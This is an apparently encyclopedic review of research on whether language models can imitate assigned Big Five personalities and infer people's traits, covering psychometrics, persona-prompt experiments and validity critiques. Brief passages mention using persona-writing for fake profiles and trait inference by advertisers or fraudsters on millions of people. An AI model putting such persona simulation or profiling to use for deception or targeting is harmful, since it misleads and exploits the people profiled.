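# Personality in language models: imitating and inferring the Big Five, and the risks of manipulation, profiling and deception

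## The Big Five and how they are measured in people and in language models

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user can ask a model to write as someone shy, quarrelsome or unusually tidy, or to infer from a stranger's messages what sort of person wrote them. Researchers who study these two abilities take their vocabulary and most of their tests from personality psychology. They usually use the Big Five, a framework that describes how people differ along five broad dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists designed the tests for people, and researchers still disagree about what a model's score means.

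### The five traits

A personality trait is a pattern of thought, feeling and behaviour that is fairly consistent across situations and stable over the years. The examples below come from *Personality Traits*, a Noba textbook chapter by Edward Diener and Richard Lucas.

| Trait | Someone low on it | Someone high on it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | has narrow interests and avoids unfamiliar moral views | is curious and enjoys seeing new hairstyles and piercings |
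| Conscientiousness | acts on the spur of the moment instead of planning | is never late for a date |
| Extraversion | prefers a quiet evening with a book to a loud party | is the life of the party |
| Agreeableness | is quick to assert their own rights | goes along with other people's political opinions |
| Neuroticism | shrugs off small annoyances | worries constantly about little things |

Most people fall somewhere in the middle of each dimension, so "introvert" and "extravert" name regions of a scale rather than two kinds of person. The five scores are mostly independent, so knowing that someone is very extraverted gives little clue to whether they worry. Each trait divides into narrower facets, which for extraversion include sociability, assertiveness and excitement-seeking. Some psychologists prefer a different list. The HEXACO model, for example, adds a sixth trait called honesty-humility,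 and people at its low end are manipulative and self-centred.

In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English words that describe people from a dictionary, then shortened the list. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that everyday language develops words for the important differences between people. Many of these words overlap in meaning, so people who call themselves friendly also tend to call themselves sociable. Psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping things that vary together, to reduce the adjectives to a few dimensions. The version with five traits, the Big Five, became the most widely accepted.

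This history matters for language models because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of such adjectives. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a study of 18 models, relied on the lexical hypothesis when they chose trait adjectives to give a model a personality. Sceptics can also point to this training, since a model that has learned which descriptions go together might reproduce the pattern of human answers without any underlying disposition. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, describe this as a fundamental, unresolved debate.

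### From ratings to a trait score

The standard way to measure the Big Five is a self-report questionnaire, in which respondents rate how well each of a list of statements ("items") describes them. Many items come from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of over 3,000 items that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg founded. Research on language models often uses two questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items (60 for each trait), and the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Both use a five-point scale, which on the IPIP-NEO runs from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate").

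Some items point the other way. Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" is a sign of low extraversion, so the scorer subtracts the rating from 6 before adding it in. The Mini-IPIP, a 20-item short form that Noba reprints, has four items on extraversion. Suppose a respondent answers them like this:

| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 2 | 2 |
| Don't talk a lot (reversed) | 4 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
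| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | 3 | 3 |
| Keep in the background (reversed) | 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |

The total is 8 on a scale from 4 to 20, which is low according to the published norms. The average, which longer questionnaires usually use instead of the sum, would be 2.0 out of 5.

Reversed items also guard against careless answering. A respondent who ticked 5 for all four statements would get 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 12, squarely in the middle, and not the maximum. The International Personality Item Pool's *New IPIP 50 item scale* recommends mixing the two kinds of item, and scattering each trait's items through the list, because this makes people attend to the content. (That scale scores emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, so agreeing with "Get stressed out easily" lowers the score. Studies differ on which end they count from.)

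### Correlation, reliability and validity

Almost every result in this field is a correlation, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it for *n* people with two scores each, a researcher first restates every score as a distance above or below the average for that measure, counted in standard deviations (the standard deviation says how spread out the scores are). If *u* and *v* are a person's two restated scores, the correlation is the average of their products:

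$$r = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n}{n}$$

A product is positive when someone is on the same side of the average on both measures and negative when the sides differ. Counting in standard deviations keeps *r* between −1 and 1. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the upper half on one has about a 60% chance of being in the upper half on the other at *r* = 0.3, and about an 86% chance at *r* = 0.9, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

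Reliability is consistency. A reliable test gives similar scores on repeated use, and its items pull in the same direction. The usual index of agreement between items is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance (the spread) of the answers to item *i*, and $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of the total scores. For four items that each have a variance of 1, the totals have a variance of 4 and alpha is 0 if the answers are uncorrelated, while the totals have a variance of 16 and alpha is 1 if they are perfectly correlated. Alpha can be negative if the items are negatively correlated on average. Serapio-García and colleagues follow the common convention that 0.70 is acceptable and 0.90 excellent.

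A known weakness of alpha is that it rises with the number of items. Sixty items with equal variances and an average correlation of only 0.1 still produce an alpha of about 0.87. A high alpha on a 300-item questionnaire is therefore less impressive than it seems, and researchers often report other indices alongside it.

A test can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the extent to which it measures what it claims to, and psychologists check this in several ways:

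- **Convergent validity** means that the test agrees with other tests of the same trait. Extraversion on the IPIP-NEO should correlate strongly with extraversion on the BFI. Serapio-García and colleagues ask for at least 0.60.
- **Discriminant validity** means that it does not agree equally well with tests of other traits. If IPIP-NEO extraversion tracked BFI agreeableness just as closely, both might be picking up some general tendency to give flattering answers. The same researchers want the matching correlations to exceed the non-matching ones by 0.40 on average.
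- **Criterion validity** means that scores relate to things outside the test in the way theory predicts. Agreeable people, for instance, should be less aggressive.

Criterion validity needs careful interpretation when the respondent is a model. A psychologist can compare a person's score with school grades or friends' opinions. Serapio-García and colleagues instead compared a model's scores with its own answers to further questionnaires on mood, aggression, values and creativity. Agreement between the questionnaires shows that a model answers consistently across subjects, but not how it behaves on other tasks.

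### How well traits predict what people do

Human traits predict single acts rather poorly, and it would be unfair to expect more of models. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour changes so much between situations that broad traits might be an illusion, which started a dispute that lasted decades. Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), concluded that both sides were right. Behaviour in one situation correlates with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative guest at a party is probably not the most talkative person in a seminar. But a person's average behaviour over one week correlates with their average over another at around 0.9.

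Those figures compare behaviour with behaviour. Predicting behaviour from questionnaire scores is harder. In *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory*, raters judged how people behaved while making small talk. Self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.37 with dominant, expressive behaviour, but agreeableness correlated at only 0.10 with friendliness and neuroticism at 0.09 with nervousness. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* describes similar results for everyday habits, from an analysis in which Elleman and colleagues correlated the Big Five with 200 ordinary activities. The average correlation for the ten activities most closely tied to each trait ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion. Since those were the ten strongest correlations out of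 200, the typical one must be weaker.

Questionnaire traits match reports from daily life more closely when those reports are averaged over many occasions. According to *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, earlier studies of younger people found correlations from 0.18 to 0.56 between questionnaire traits and such averages. Correlations with outcomes that build up over months or years are modest but dependable. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses, reports that conscientiousness correlates at 0.28 with academic performance and at 0.20 with job performance.

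A correlation of 0.3 between a trait score and a single action would be respectable in people, and 0.8 would be extraordinary. This standard is harder to apply to models, because human samples consist mostly of people near the middle of each scale. An experimenter who makes a model extremely extraverted in half the trials and extremely introverted in the other half has widened the range of scores, which by itself raises correlations.

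### How a language model takes the test

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, written $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It can pick the most likely token every time, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers on different runs.

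Developers first train a base model on a vast body of text to predict how the text continues. Given a questionnaire item and its rating scale, a base model may continue with a rating or with the next item, since either could naturally follow in a document. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and suitable responses, often using human judgements of its output as well. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most public chatbots. Because the further training rewards helpful, pleasant behaviour, it may also shape the model's answers to a personality test.

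A persona prompt is text that assigns a model a character or traits to adopt. It may be a biography. In one prompt, Serapio-García and colleagues asked the model to answer as someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter, then gave it a test statement and the rating scale. A persona prompt may also name traits directly, using adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" and qualifiers such as "very" or "extremely". Personas can also affect behavior outside questionnaires. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had copies of one Llama model play a foraging game with positions from 1 (safe) to 9 (lucrative but dangerous). The average position was 3.1 with a risk-averse persona, 7.2 with a risk-seeking one and 4.3 with none.

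Biographies also help researchers calculate correlations, which require many respondents who differ from one another, because a single model is only one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five wordings of the rating scale to make 1,250 simulated respondents for each model. The resulting correlations compare different prompts given to the same model, rather than different people as in human research, and their size depends partly on how varied the prompts are.

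There are two ways to get a rating out of the model. One is to let it generate text and look for the number in the reply. This is how people actually use chatbots, but the reply may hedge, refuse or offer a paragraph about being an AI with no personality. The other is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers. If "4" is likelier than "1", "2", "3" or "5" as the next piece of text, the researcher records a 4. (Where a company does not reveal the probabilities, software can force a similar choice by allowing only those five outputs.)

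Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each answer option always produces a usable answer. Serapio-García and colleagues also presented each item separately, because earlier answers can influence later ones when a model completes a whole questionnaire in one conversation. These choices make the test somewhat less realistic. A forced choice gives a number even where the model, writing freely, would have declined to rate itself. It also hides how close the probabilities were, since a 4 that was slightly more likely than a 3 counts the same as a 4 that was much more likely. Because of such differences in method, two studies of the same model can report different scores without either having made a mistake.

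### Three separate disputes

Arguments about personality in language models often run together questions that need different evidence.

Questionnaire scores, writing and choices are all evidence of whether a model can display the traits that someone assigns to it. The model's writing and choices may not match its scores.

To test whether a model can infer other people's traits, a researcher gives it something a person has written and compares its estimate with that person's own questionnaire score. The test doesn't depend on whether the model has a personality of its own. The questionnaire score is an imperfect measure of the person's traits, which limits how closely the model's estimate can match it.

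We can't tell from a test score whether a model's ability to imitate or infer personality makes harm more likely. A model might imitate a warm, outgoing friend flawlessly and still persuade nobody. An estimate of neuroticism that is too weak for judging one individual might still be useful to an advertiser or a fraudster who applies it to millions of people. To assess the risk, we need experiments on persuasion and deception, and evidence of what people actually do with these systems.

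## The case that models can take on a specified personality

Researchers who take this view say that a large instruction-tuned model answers personality questionnaires consistently enough to meet the standards psychologists set for human tests, and that a short prompt can raise or lower its score on any Big Five trait. Most of the evidence comes from *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, which Serapio-García and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They use the term "synthetic" personality to distinguish these findings from the claim that the model has a character of its own, which the findings do not require.

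### Early attempts

In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), Jiang, Xu and colleagues turned statements from the International Personality Item Pool into a multiple-choice test for models, the Machine Personality Inventory. They also looked for a good way to raise a chosen trait in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They started with an instruction that only named the trait, then replaced it with adjectives from psychological research (for extraversion, "talkative", "outgoing", "energetic" and so on). Finally, they had GPT-3.5 expand the adjectives into a short portrait of such a person and used the portrait as the prompt.

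With these portraits, agreeableness rose from 3.58 to 5.00, the maximum, but neuroticism rose only from 3.12 to 3.75. The bare instruction worked about as well for some traits and very slightly better for conscientiousness. Control was also rather imprecise. The extraverted portrait raised extraversion by 0.6 points, but it also raised conscientiousness by 0.7 and cut neuroticism by 1.5, so GPT-3.5 came across as calmer and more capable as well as more sociable.

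Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write about imaginary situations, such as waiting for a late friend at a party full of strangers. Fifty people judged whether each passage showed more or less of the trait than a passage from the unprompted model. Their judgement matched the researchers' intention 92% of the time for low extraversion but only 45% of the time for low conscientiousness, which is worse than guessing. (Each of these figures comes from a single passage, so they are rough.)

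In *PersonaLLM*, a case study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found large differences in the intended direction on all five BFI traits. Readers could recognise some traits in the models' writing with up to 80% accuracy, though they did significantly worse when they knew an AI had written it. Later researchers extended the approach beyond the Big Five. *SAC* (2025), for example, adapts the Machine Personality Inventory to sixteen traits and adds a way to control each one's intensity.

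### Checking the scores against human standards

A model could pass all of these tests and still score high in agreeableness on one questionnaire and low on another. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 shorter scales for characteristics that correlate with personality in people, such as aggression and creativity. The models came from the PaLM (Google), Llama 2 (Meta), Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) and GPT (OpenAI) families. Each model rated 419 statements under each of 1,250 prompts, for a total of 523,750 ratings.

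The researchers gave the model each statement separately. Earlier researchers had entered whole questionnaires at once, according to *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, where Serapio-García was a student. Entering them whole can inflate the reliability figures, because a model that has just called itself talkative may then call itself outgoing only because of its earlier answer.

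The 50 short biographies in the prompts made the simulated respondents differ from one another, which is necessary for measuring a correlation. Each imaginary person took both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI, so their scores on the two tests could be paired. Random answers would also have varied, but a high score on one test would have had no connection to any particular score on the other. One of the 50 people is usually very shy and has trouble getting along with family, while another parties hard in Atlanta's clubs. If a model's answers reflect these descriptions, the first should score lower on extraversion than the second on both questionnaires. Most of the biographies are less revealing and mention little more than jobs, pets and favourite foods.

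The table gives results for seven of the models. A figure ending in B, such as 70B, is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Average *r*, same trait on both questionnaires | Average *r*, different traits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
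| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

Instruction tuning made the largest difference. Llama 2 70B and Llama 2-Chat 70B are the same size, but agreement between the two questionnaires was zero for the base model and 0.80 for the tuned one. Size also helped among tuned models, as the two versions of Flan-PaLM show. Reliability followed the same pattern. GPT-4o's alphas on the IPIP-NEO were all 0.95 or higher, while those of the base Llama 2 70B ranged from −0.63 to 0.07. Alpha tends to rise with the number of items, and the questionnaire has 60 per trait, so values that low mean that the base model's answers were practically unrelated to one another.

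The best models also passed the comparison with other scales. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with its scores on a scale for valuing achievement. Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that whatever makes larger, tuned models better at following instructions and understanding text also improves their results on these tests. All 18 models are now old, and if that explanation is right, current ones should do at least as well.

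These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, the 1,250 respondents are 50 biographies, each repeated with 25 combinations of wording, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. This doesn't threaten the main result, because even with only 50 respondents a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.94. The second reason is more serious. Correlations between different traits average 0.42 for GPT-4o, although the five traits are mostly independent in people. GPT-4o still meets the researchers' standard, which is based on the gap between matching and non-matching correlations, because its gap is above 0.40. But a good part of what its scores share seems to reflect something broader than any one trait.

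### Setting a trait with adjectives

To test the second half of the claim, Serapio-García and colleagues needed prompts that could raise or lower a trait by degrees. They started with the psychologist Lewis Goldberg's list of adjectives that mark the two ends of each trait, and a specialist in psychological testing filled gaps in the list. The result was 104 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as "silent" and "talkative" or "lazy" and "hardworking". Adding qualifiers like "a bit" and "extremely" turned each pair into a nine-level scale. For talkativeness, level 1 is "extremely silent", level 5 is "neither silent nor talkative" and level 9 is "extremely talkative".

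To simulate a fairly extraverted person, level 7, the researchers prompt the model to respond in a way that matches a description. The description opens with one of the biographies, perhaps that of someone who likes gardening, photography, travel and baking pies. The researchers then add a sentence of adjectives without qualifiers: "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." For level 9, they put "extremely" before each adjective. For level 4, they use the opposite adjectives, so the same gardener is described as "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent" and so on. A questionnaire statement and its rating scale complete the prompt.

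In the first experiment, the researchers set only one of the five traits in each prompt. They combined the five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts, and each model answered all 300 IPIP-NEO items for every prompt. They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on whether the scores rise in the intended order. For GPT-4o, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.98 on every trait.

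However, rank correlation alone makes weaker models look better than they are. Mistral 7B Instruct had a rank correlation of 0.76 on neuroticism, even though its median score rose only from 2.75 at the lowest level to 3.44 at the highest. The difference between the scores at the two extremes is more informative, and by that measure the larger models did very well. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 to 4.90 on a scale from 1 to 5.

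The second experiment set all five traits at once, each to either extremely low or extremely high. Pairing each of the 32 possible combinations with 50 biographies produced 1,600 prompts. The table compares GPT-4o's median scores in the two experiments.

| Trait | One trait set: lowest and highest level | All five set: lowest and highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.02 and 4.90 | 1.23 and 4.57 |
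| Agreeableness | 1.07 and 4.66 | 1.88 and 4.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.23 and 4.85 | 1.75 and 3.95 |
| Neuroticism | 1.27 and 4.60 | 2.08 and 4.32 |
| Openness | 1.12 and 4.42 | 1.80 and 4.17 |

The average distance fell from 3.5 points to 2.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse, averaging 1.0. Serapio-García and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to size, since a model has to keep track of five lists of adjectives at once. Some of the 32 combinations also describe unusual people, such as someone extremely anxious, extremely sociable and extremely lazy, and the adjectives for one trait can imply something about the others. Anyone designing a chatbot or a fictional character probably wants to specify a whole personality, so the five-trait figures are the better guide to what prompts can do in practice.

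"At will" is also too strong for some traits. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions and found that prompts had limited success in producing low conscientiousness or high psychopathy. Low conscientiousness is the same trait that readers failed to recognise in GPT-3.5's passages. One possible reason is that instruction tuning rewards diligent, helpful answers, which makes a careless character hard to keep up. GPT-4o's 1.23 for conscientiousness suggests that this is less of a problem on a questionnaire, where the model only has to choose a number. (Prompts are not the only option, since developers can also train a trait into a model.)

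A more basic worry about testing a prompt with a questionnaire is that a model that has just read "I'm extremely silent" only needs to understand English to reject a statement about being talkative. Serapio-García and colleagues partly anticipated this when they chose the IPIP-NEO as their main test. Its items describe habits and preferences, such as preferring variety to routine, and rely less on trait adjectives than the BFI does. Even so, high scores after such a prompt show that the model understood the description and applied it consistently. They don't show whether the trait carries over into other tasks, so the researchers had to test the model on something other than a questionnaire.

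### From questionnaires to social media posts

The researchers had the largest model from each of four families (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) write Facebook status updates. They reused the 2,250 descriptions from the single-trait experiment, and the prompt asked for 20 updates on topics such as work, family, romance and television. They ran each prompt 25 times for every model except Flan-PaLM, aiming for 1.125 million posts from each of those models. They then estimated the writer's traits with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on real people's status updates.

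Across the four models, questionnaire scores correlated at an average of 0.67 with the traits that Apply Magic Sauce estimated from the posts. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.38 for people. The level named in the prompt predicted the posts even better, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 for Flan-PaLM and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The lowest single correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM's posts.

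It would be a mistake to conclude from this that a model's questionnaire reveals more about it than a person's does. The prompt told the model to make every update verbose and to reflect the person's character. People who post about their lunch are under no such instruction. The experimenters also pushed traits to extremes that few people reach, which raises correlations by itself. If *r* is the correlation in an ordinary group, and the trait scores in a second group are *u* times as spread out, the correlation in the second group should be

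$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2-1)}}$$

provided that the underlying relation between trait and text, and the noise around it, stay the same. With *r* = 0.38 and *u* = 2.2, the result is 0.67. So a spread a little over twice the human one could account for the whole difference. The actual contribution may be smaller, because four fifths of the prompts left any given trait alone, and this kept the overall spread down.

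Another objection is that the model may be repeating adjectives from the prompt in its posts. A model that has read "extremely moral" and "extremely honest" can use those words in its status updates, and a program that estimates personality from vocabulary will then rate the writer as agreeable. Serapio-García and colleagues argued that models would be less likely to do this in status updates, but they did not test this. Their samples show some repetition. In Flan-PaLM's posts for an extremely agreeable person, the writer calls their mother the most moral person they know and says honesty is the most important quality in life.

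Leakage doesn't explain everything. Among the most common words in Flan-PaLM's posts for extreme neuroticism, "depressed" and "nervous" come from the adjective list, but "hate", "stressed" and "sad" do not. In the posts for extremely low conscientiousness, the writer plays video games all day, which probably comes from the prompt, since one of the 50 biographies describes a 32-year-old who lives with their parents and does just that. But the writer also wakes from a four-hour nap at 2:20 in the afternoon and watches the same television series for the fourth time in a week, which neither that biography nor the adjectives mention. Deleting the 104 adjectives and closely related words from the posts and scoring what remains would test the effect of leakage directly.

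Whether a few adjectives came from the prompt doesn't matter to someone running a fake profile, as long as readers believe in the person. The objection matters much more to someone testing whether an assigned trait affects choices that the prompt doesn't describe. Writing in character is still a kind of description, and a model's description of itself can differ from its behaviour. Serapio-García told St John's College that a chatbot can report being very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) also reports a gap between answers and behaviour.

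### Answering for 816 real people

The personalities in these experiments were invented, so there was no real person to compare them with. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used data from 816 real people in China. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they had filled in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine other scales, which covered traits and experiences such as stress, anxiety, self-compassion, resilience and ways of coping. The researchers gave a model one person's 20 Big Five answers, told it to play that person, and had it fill in the other nine scales. They repeated this for all 816 people with seven families of models, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave the models no examples of how anyone had answered the nine scales.

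Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether the models reproduced the correlations between scales found in people, such as the one between neuroticism and stress. They calculated the correlation for each pair of scales (or parts of scales) twice, once from people's real answers and once from a model's answers, and compared the two sets. The human correlations accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the models' correlations (R² > 0.88), and for 92% in Gemini's case. A simpler program that matched questionnaire items by similarity of meaning reached only 52%, so the models were doing more than matching similar statements.

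Further evidence comes from *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a specialised system could predict the correlations between pairs of questionnaire items. All three beat the vast majority of laypeople and of academic experts.

The models in Liu and colleagues' study exaggerated the links between traits. For Gemini, the line relating its correlations to the human ones had a slope of 1.42, so a difference of 0.20 between two human correlations became one of about 0.28. The researchers interpret this as a kind of idealisation, in which the models role-play respondents who don't misread questions or lose concentration. Such lapses weaken the correlations between real people's answers. When the researchers corrected the human correlations for this unreliability,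 the slopes fell to around 1.

The models may also exaggerate because they work out nine scales from the same 20 answers. This leaves out everything else that makes people differ, such as a recent bereavement or an easy job, so the scales are bound to move together too neatly. In one of the researchers' own tests, an ordinary linear regression, a statistical formula fitted to the data, also exaggerated, with a slope of about 1.55. The exaggeration is therefore not evidence of psychological insight. The close match in the overall pattern is better evidence, because the models had no access to the answers that the regression learned from.

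A model can get the overall pattern right and still be wrong about individual people. For example, a model that gave every neurotic person a high stress score would reproduce the link between neuroticism and stress, but it would be wrong about each neurotic person who was having a quiet year. When Liu and colleagues compared the models' scores with people's real ones, the average correlation ranged from 0.37 for Gemini to 0.44 for Claude. At 0.44, the model's answers account for about 19% of the variation between people. If someone's real score is in the upper half, the model will put them there about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

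Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models can "precisely predict" individual traits, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Their better argument is that 20 answers about personality contain limited information about someone's stress or coping style, which limits how well any method could do. A correlation of 0.44 from 20 answers is respectable by the standards of personality research. But it means that the model is playing a plausible person with those Big Five answers, who may differ a good deal from the person who gave them.

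The models seem to work from such a type. Several of them write out their reasoning before responding, and in it they typically condensed the 20 answers into a short sketch, such as a person who is sensitive, imaginative and prone to worry. When the researchers gave a model this sketch without the answers, its accuracy about individuals dropped slightly, from 0.44 to 0.40 in Claude's case.

Models may simulate more varied people when given richer descriptions. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) describes a method that replaces brief descriptions with structured interviews, designed using the procedures psychologists follow to construct tests. In three experiments, the differences between simulated respondents were more human-like, and their scores predicted behaviour related to personality.

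## The case that a model's test scores do not describe a personality

Serapio-García and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, gave the model a person to imitate, such as an invented gardener or a real respondent in China. The scores are much harder to interpret when the model rates itself without a biography. Anything that can produce a digit from 1 to 5 can get a score on a questionnaire. Sceptics argue that psychologists can treat a person's score as a description of their personality only because they spent decades checking their tests on people, and that models fail many of the same checks.

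### What 244 models have in common

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first assessed the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning how well their statements suit what they are supposed to measure. The original statements, written for people, did not describe language models well enough, but statements adapted for models could. The researchers then gave the best of the five questionnaires to 244 models from 49 families.

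Differences between language models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The rest was variation within each model, which can include differences between traits or between repeated answers. In the simplest statistical model of such data, two scores from the same language model would correlate at 0.03, so they would be hardly more alike than scores from two different language models.

One explanation is that developers train their chatbots towards much the same polite, diligent manner, and 244 equally polite models would differ very little even if their politeness were a stable disposition. But the Big Five describes how individuals differ, so if the models barely differ, nobody can use their scores to choose the more conscientious of two.

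A stronger objection is that the models' answers lack the factor structure found in human data. Factor analysis of people's answers puts statements about parties and chatting in one cluster and statements about worrying in another, largely separate one. This pattern justifies adding up the answers in a cluster and calling the total "extraversion" or "neuroticism". In the models' answers, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two measures that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance.

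When a personality test's factor structure fails, the scoring key still produces five numbers, but their names no longer correspond to five separate traits. School marks can have the same problem. If marks in French, history, biology and music rise and fall together almost perfectly, something lies behind them, perhaps general diligence or one lenient teacher, but a parent who has seen the French mark learns almost nothing from the other three.

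The merged dimension may be something like how thoroughly a developer has trained a model to be a good assistant. When Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the results suggested that the extra training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. Contreras found a similar dimension with a questionnaire written for models. The answers of 25 models produced five stable factors, and one of them was a broad "good assistant" factor that drew on 11 of the 12 characteristics behind the questionnaire. None of the five clearly matched a Big Five trait. (With only 25 models, even a correlation of 0.53 was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so some overlap is possible.)

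The same problem had appeared earlier in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), where no model, whatever the prompt, showed the clean five-block pattern that people produce on the BFI-2, a newer version of the BFI. The paper concludes that the test is not measurement invariant, meaning that the same score can stand for different things in a person and in a model. This is a problem for the popular practice of comparing models' scores with people's. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026), seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. These more flattering ratings don't establish that the models are more agreeable in the human sense of the word.

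### Six requirements for a trait

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) had made a conceptual case a few months earlier in *LLMs Aren't Human*. They listed six characteristics that psychologists commonly include in definitions of personality traits, and reviewed the research on models for evidence of each. They concluded that models do not fully meet any of them.

| Traits in people | Evidence from models |
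|---|---|
| are internal dispositions | Answers are often consistent with one another, but they vary with the test format and may only reflect patterns in the training text |
| are stable over time | There are few studies, and they disagree |
| are consistent across situations | Scores change with the prompt, the assigned character and the conversation partner |
| differ between individuals | Most models have the same socially desirable profile |
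| influence behaviour | Assigned traits affect some tasks, but self-reports often fail to predict behaviour such as honesty |
| summarise a person well | Statements such as "I leave my belongings around" make little sense for a model, and models often refuse to answer |

Some of these points are weaker than others. A lack of evidence that scores are stable over time doesn't show that they are unstable, and a developer who keeps a model's parameters unchanged can test the same model again years later. Consistency across situations is a demanding standard even for people, as Mischel argued. But models change much more easily than people do. A few adjectives moved GPT-4o's median extraversion score from one end of the scale almost to the other.

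The objection to human-specific statements also lost some of its force when adapted statements passed the later test of content validity. But the rest of the case is stronger for it, because even the best of the five questionnaires failed to produce five factors. The problem therefore goes beyond statements that only suit humans, such as those about parties. Zierahn and colleagues would prefer researchers to measure what models do in particular tasks and look for stable characteristics specific to models, such as how strictly they follow instructions.

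### Agreeing with both sides

Personality tests include reversed items to detect respondents who agree with everything. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* reports that language models often answered yes to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted".

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, worked out how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 instruction-tuned models, one statement at a time, and compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. Suppose that a respondent has a trait level $\theta$ on the five-point scale and a response bias $b$, a tendency to choose higher numbers (or lower ones, if $b$ is negative) whatever the statement. Ignoring random noise, the average rating is $R_f$ for ordinary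 items and $R_r$ for reversed ones:

$$R_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R_r = (6 - \theta) + b$$

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so a researcher can separate them:

$$\theta = 3 + \frac{R_f - R_r}{2} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{R_f + R_r}{2} - 3$$

For example, a model that averages 4.2 on extraverted statements and 3.6 on introverted ones has a trait level of 3.3 and a bias of 0.9. A test with only extraverted statements would score it at 4.2, clearly extraverted, while one with only introverted statements would score it at 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, on the introverted side.

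Among people, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait, as we should expect if traits drive the answers. Among models, it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. If $\rho$ is this correlation, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the differences between respondents, which is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five models gave the same number to every statement, but the correlations among models stayed positive when these five were excluded.

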